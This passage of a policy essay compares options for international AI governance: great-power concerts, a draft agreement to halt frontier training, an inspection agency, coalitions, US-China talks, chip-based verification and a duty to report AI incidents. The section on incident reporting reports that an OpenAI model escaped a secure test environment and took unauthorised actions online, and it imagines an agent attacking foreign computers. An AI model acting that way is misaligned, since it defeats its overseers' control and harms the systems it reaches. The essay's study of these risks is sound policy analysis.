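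For AI, expulsion is a problem mainly in the case of China. The concert could expel Russia without losing a leading developer of frontier models. But if China attacked Taiwan, the other members would have to either keep an aggressor in a forum built on respect for borders or expel the state whose participation matters most to any agreement on AI. This dilemma follows from the concert's design, but Haass and Kupchan do not discuss it in connection with AI.

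In a March 2022 interview, *Russia puts the strength of NATO alliance to the test*, Haass said that the UN's founders had never really meant it to be used by one great power against another, and that the great powers' vetoes had led to the present gridlock. He was talking about the Security Council, but a concert that included Russia would have had much the same problem. He neither defended nor abandoned the 2021 proposal in his answer, and it isn't clear whether he would still give Russia a seat.

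### Kupchan's 2026 version

Kupchan has continued to develop the idea under his own name. He set out a new version in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in September 2026 and published a book, *Bringing Order to Anarchy*, in October. He now proposes a network of concerts instead of a single one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New CFR Book by Charles A. Kupchan Provides a Guide* describes these as steering groups of great powers that would include both democracies and autocracies. Hashmi's *The case of a global concert* (2026) describes a body that would meet daily in one city, with "subconcerts" for flashpoints such as Ukraine and Iran and with no charter or binding commitments.

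Regions matter more in this version. Kupchan expects power to keep spreading and each region to increasingly follow its own rules as a result. He wants the concerts to provide some coordination from above. In the Foreign Policy essay, which Zman Yisrael (2026) published in Hebrew translation, he presents the network as a complement to the UN, which regional bodies would support from below. He also names Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Turkey as rising powers that will act independently. Of these, only India had its own seat in the 2021 design.

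Hashmi asks whether a voluntary body can work, using evidence from Asia. ASEAN cannot compel its members, but decades of regular meetings have given them a habit of consulting each other. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation was also voluntary, but its summits were irregular and stopped when relations soured. She suggests that continuity may matter more than enforcement. But the South Asian case may show that governments keep meeting only while relations are tolerable, and a concert would have to survive when they are not. She also cites the Berlin conference of 1884–85, where European powers partitioned Africa with no Africans present, as a warning about what strong states do when they meet alone.

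These are Kupchan's views, and Haass has not adopted them, though he did endorse Kupchan's book, *Bringing Order to Anarchy* (Kupchan 2026). His comment in the publisher's material praises "an optimistic yet grounded vision of a contemporary world order" and the book's attention to America's problems at home, but does not mention concerts. Endorsements are usually short and friendly, so this one is weak evidence of whether Haass prefers a network to a single forum, or still wants either.

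Kupchan's recent work treats AI mainly as a threat to jobs. *Between Two Orders* cites early evidence that firms adopting AI reduce their workforce, and Kupchan worries that the job losses will further weaken the political centre in democracies. He also lists the need to "manage technological advance" among the reasons for countries to cooperate across ideological lines, but he does not propose rules for AI or a council to write them. In the Georgetown SFS interview *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*, he said that many professors of international affairs, himself included, had "scant exposure to AI, its likely trajectory and its political and geopolitical impact".

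## Treaties, agencies, coalitions and US-China talks compared

Haass has recommended routine US-China diplomacy on AI, but he hasn't said what it should produce. Others have been more definite. Some want to halt frontier development or open it to inspectors, while two critics of arms control think almost any agreement would mainly help China.

### The rival proposals

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They think nobody knows how to make an AI far more capable than humans behave as intended, so developers have to stop until somebody does. One country can't do this alone. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, a Chinese company would catch up in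 about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

So they would have a US-Chinese council run the agreement and bring in nearly every other state, offering access to AI infrastructure to those that join and imposing sanctions on those that don't. They admit that this would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the political will for it does not exist. Someone who puts the risk of extinction far below 10 percent might still want a halt for other reasons, such as preventing mass unemployment, but the sacrifices would be much harder to justify.

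An IAEA-style agency would let development continue under inspection. Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed one for "superintelligence efforts" in 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The attraction is that inspectors would concentrate on the few projects powerful enough to endanger other countries and leave everyday uses of AI to national governments.

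Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested building verification gradually in an address to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, he would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Roytburg points out that well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing requirements that Amodei and Altman favour. That is a reason to examine the details closely, though it doesn't make inspection a bad idea.

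In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argue that the search for a single institution is a mistake. AI governance has to build scientific understanding, set standards, share benefits and protect security, and they think these tasks call for institutions with different members. Poorer countries have a claim to a say in how the benefits are shared, for example, but a group that works on military uses may need only a few states. Several bodies can also start work without waiting for a treaty. Klein and Patrick concede that nobody would be in charge, which could lead to gaps and duplication. Their approach is close to Haass's "messy multilateralism", although they give universal bodies a larger role.

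Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject all of this. They argue that American companies would obey an agreement because American courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and failed to punish. Instead of negotiating, they would deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise, and develop American AI as fast as possible.

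Dodge and Hochberg's argument about cheating is persuasive against an agreement that nobody can check, but weaker against one with good verification, which parties include because they expect each other to cheat. Much of their disagreement with supporters of a treaty is therefore about what inspectors could find.

### What inspectors could count

Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors could find very little. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They conclude that inspections and ceilings can't cover computing time, trained models or engineering talent. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of their article that contains this argument.)

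Scher and colleagues would inspect chips instead. Frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the supply chain runs through a small number of companies. Their plan would work roughly like this:

1. Police and intelligence agencies locate existing chips from sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.
2. Governments track new chips from the factory onward.
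3. Owners move their chips into monitored facilities.
4. Inspectors check whether the chips there are running existing models or training new ones.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would have covered it.

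Limits this low make the counting difficult. An Nvidia B200 chip can perform about 4.5 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, about 170 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, and two would reach 10^22. Inspectors would therefore have to find equipment that fits in a single room, as well as data centres large enough to see from a satellite. Better algorithms also let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of computing, so the limits would probably have to fall over time.

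Chips are still a workable stand-in for nuclear material, and the largest data centres use so much electricity that outsiders can find them. The nuclear analogy fails for model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour. An inspector who counts chips can't tell whether someone has copied the weights, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

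Research ideas are even harder to inspect. The draft agreement would ban some research into better algorithms and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it, which is closer to counter-intelligence than to the IAEA's accounting. Verification is therefore most promising for limits on training new models and least promising for rules on how governments or criminals use existing ones.

Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on knowing where chips are. They report that Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. If governments can't trace chips well enough to verify a treaty, they will also struggle to keep chips from China. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that a treaty requires more accurate tracking, because export controls still slow China down if they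 miss a fifth of the chips, whereas a whole secret programme might go undetected if a treaty missed that many.

### If a leading power stays out

A UN scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to Tanner and colleagues. A rule binding both countries would cover most frontier development, while one that left out the United States would cover little of it. This is the best argument for starting with the two powers. But a complete halt would also have to cover the remaining 10 percent, and terrorists could use a downloaded model without a supercomputer.

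All 193 UN members could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In the consultations beforehand, governments' top priority was building their own capacity to use AI, while most other groups ranked safety first. The dialogue produced discussion but no rules, and its mandate currently covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise its evidence.

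China and the United States have each gathered partners without the other. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, none of them a major Western democracy. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories after its June summit. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as partly a complaint about American chip controls. Klein and Patrick warned in 2024 that rival institutions could put narrow interests ahead of shared goals, and these two groups seem to fit that warning.

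On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the US and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

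The compact is only a proposal, and the American government seems harder to persuade to join than the Chinese one. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen two months later he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Xi's statement commits China to very little, but it would make a general declaration easy for China to sign.

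### Whether informal talks restrain anyone

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little because the two sides wanted to discuss different things. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Singer was more hopeful about 2026, partly because a Chinese laboratory had begun to test its models for extreme risks. He advised the two governments to compare testing methods but not to trade chips for safety promises.

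Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue, which began in September when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that two days later both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and another dialogue to be held in November.

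Prescott suspected the channel might amount to Bessent and his counterpart agreeing to answer their phones. He also cited a report that China had not committed itself, but the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the plan in a statement on 26 September.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This pledge goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a general could order an attack and leave every later decision to software without breaking the pledge as Bessent worded it, and neither government has explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

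Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. By late November, the talks had produced a way to communicate and a broad promise about military AI, but no limit on the models either country may build. Bessent had not promised such a limit. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says the dialogue is meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

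In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, argues that a real limit is unlikely for now. He puts the American lead at six months to a year, which is small enough for China to believe it can still win. Both governments want to reduce the risks of AI, but they care more about leading in it.

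McGuire finds no case in which two unequal rivals agreed to limit a vital technology when the agreement would have taken away the leader's advantage or constrained the weaker side before it had accepted defeat. The United States and the Soviet Union usually signed when they were roughly equal. The main exception was the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had already concluded that his country could not afford the arms race. McGuire therefore wants Washington to convince China that it can't catch up. Like Dodge and Hochberg, he would restrain China first, but he would do so to get an agreement later.

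His history also suggests that a deal could come if China caught up with the United States, though he would hardly recommend that. The bigger problem with his plan is that waiting for China to give up isn't safe if dangerous AI systems are only a few years away. The Cold War had lasted four decades when Gorbachev gave way, and Scher and colleagues expect an AI agreement to become harder to verify as chips spread and algorithms improve.

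McGuire's precedents also concern limits on weapons, but rivals have made many other kinds of agreements. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war, and neither had to give up any missiles. An agreement of this type is the most plausible result of the diplomacy Haass recommends, although he has not proposed one for AI.

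### A duty to report serious AI incidents

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment and attacks computers in other countries. Such an escape has already happened. Prescott describes how OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after one escaped from a secure environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet. Any of the four routes could include a duty to report, which would oblige the government of the developer's country to tell others promptly what had happened and which systems were in danger.

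| Route | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens if China or the United States refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive treaty | Every state that ratifies it | The other parties, or a secretariat | Incidents at that country's developers fall outside the duty |
| IAEA-style agency | Member states and the developers they open to inspection | Inspectors, who compare reports with company records | Inspectors can't enter, so the agency depends on what others notice |
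| Coalition of the willing | Its members, often only politically | Each member's own regulator | The others share reports but may hear late, or never, about incidents there |
| Great-power understanding | The two governments, usually only politically | Each government's intelligence services | There is no understanding |

A treaty on reporting AI incidents is less far-fetched than one imposing a halt. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires states to give early notice of nuclear accidents whose effects may cross borders. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. But workers at a Swedish power station had detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. The victims of an AI incident might see only an ordinary cyberattack and not know which company's model was behind it. Since AI incidents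 are easier to hide, an inspector's right to read company records would matter more than it does for nuclear accidents.

A coalition could start sooner. G7 leaders discussed incident sharing at their summit in Évian in June 2026, and their governments could agree on a common reporting form without other countries' consent. They would learn more about American incidents but nothing new about Chinese ones.

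The rules for the US-China channel are still vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger an alert, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

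AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases of unexpected behaviour, so if the two governments set the reporting threshold too low, important warnings will get lost among trivial ones. If they set it too high, either can keep quiet about almost anything. Each also has a reason to say little, since an honest report may reveal a weakness to its main rival. A government can report only what it knows, so under any of the four routes it would need a domestic law requiring companies to tell it first.

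The US-China channel could still be the first step toward a treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments negotiated changes, and the treaty opened for signature the next year, though China and France did not join until 1992. If Washington and Beijing agreed on what counts as an incident and what a report must contain, other states could adopt the same terms and later make them binding. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricted countries other than the two that drafted it, while a duty to report AI incidents would fall most heavily on the United States and China.
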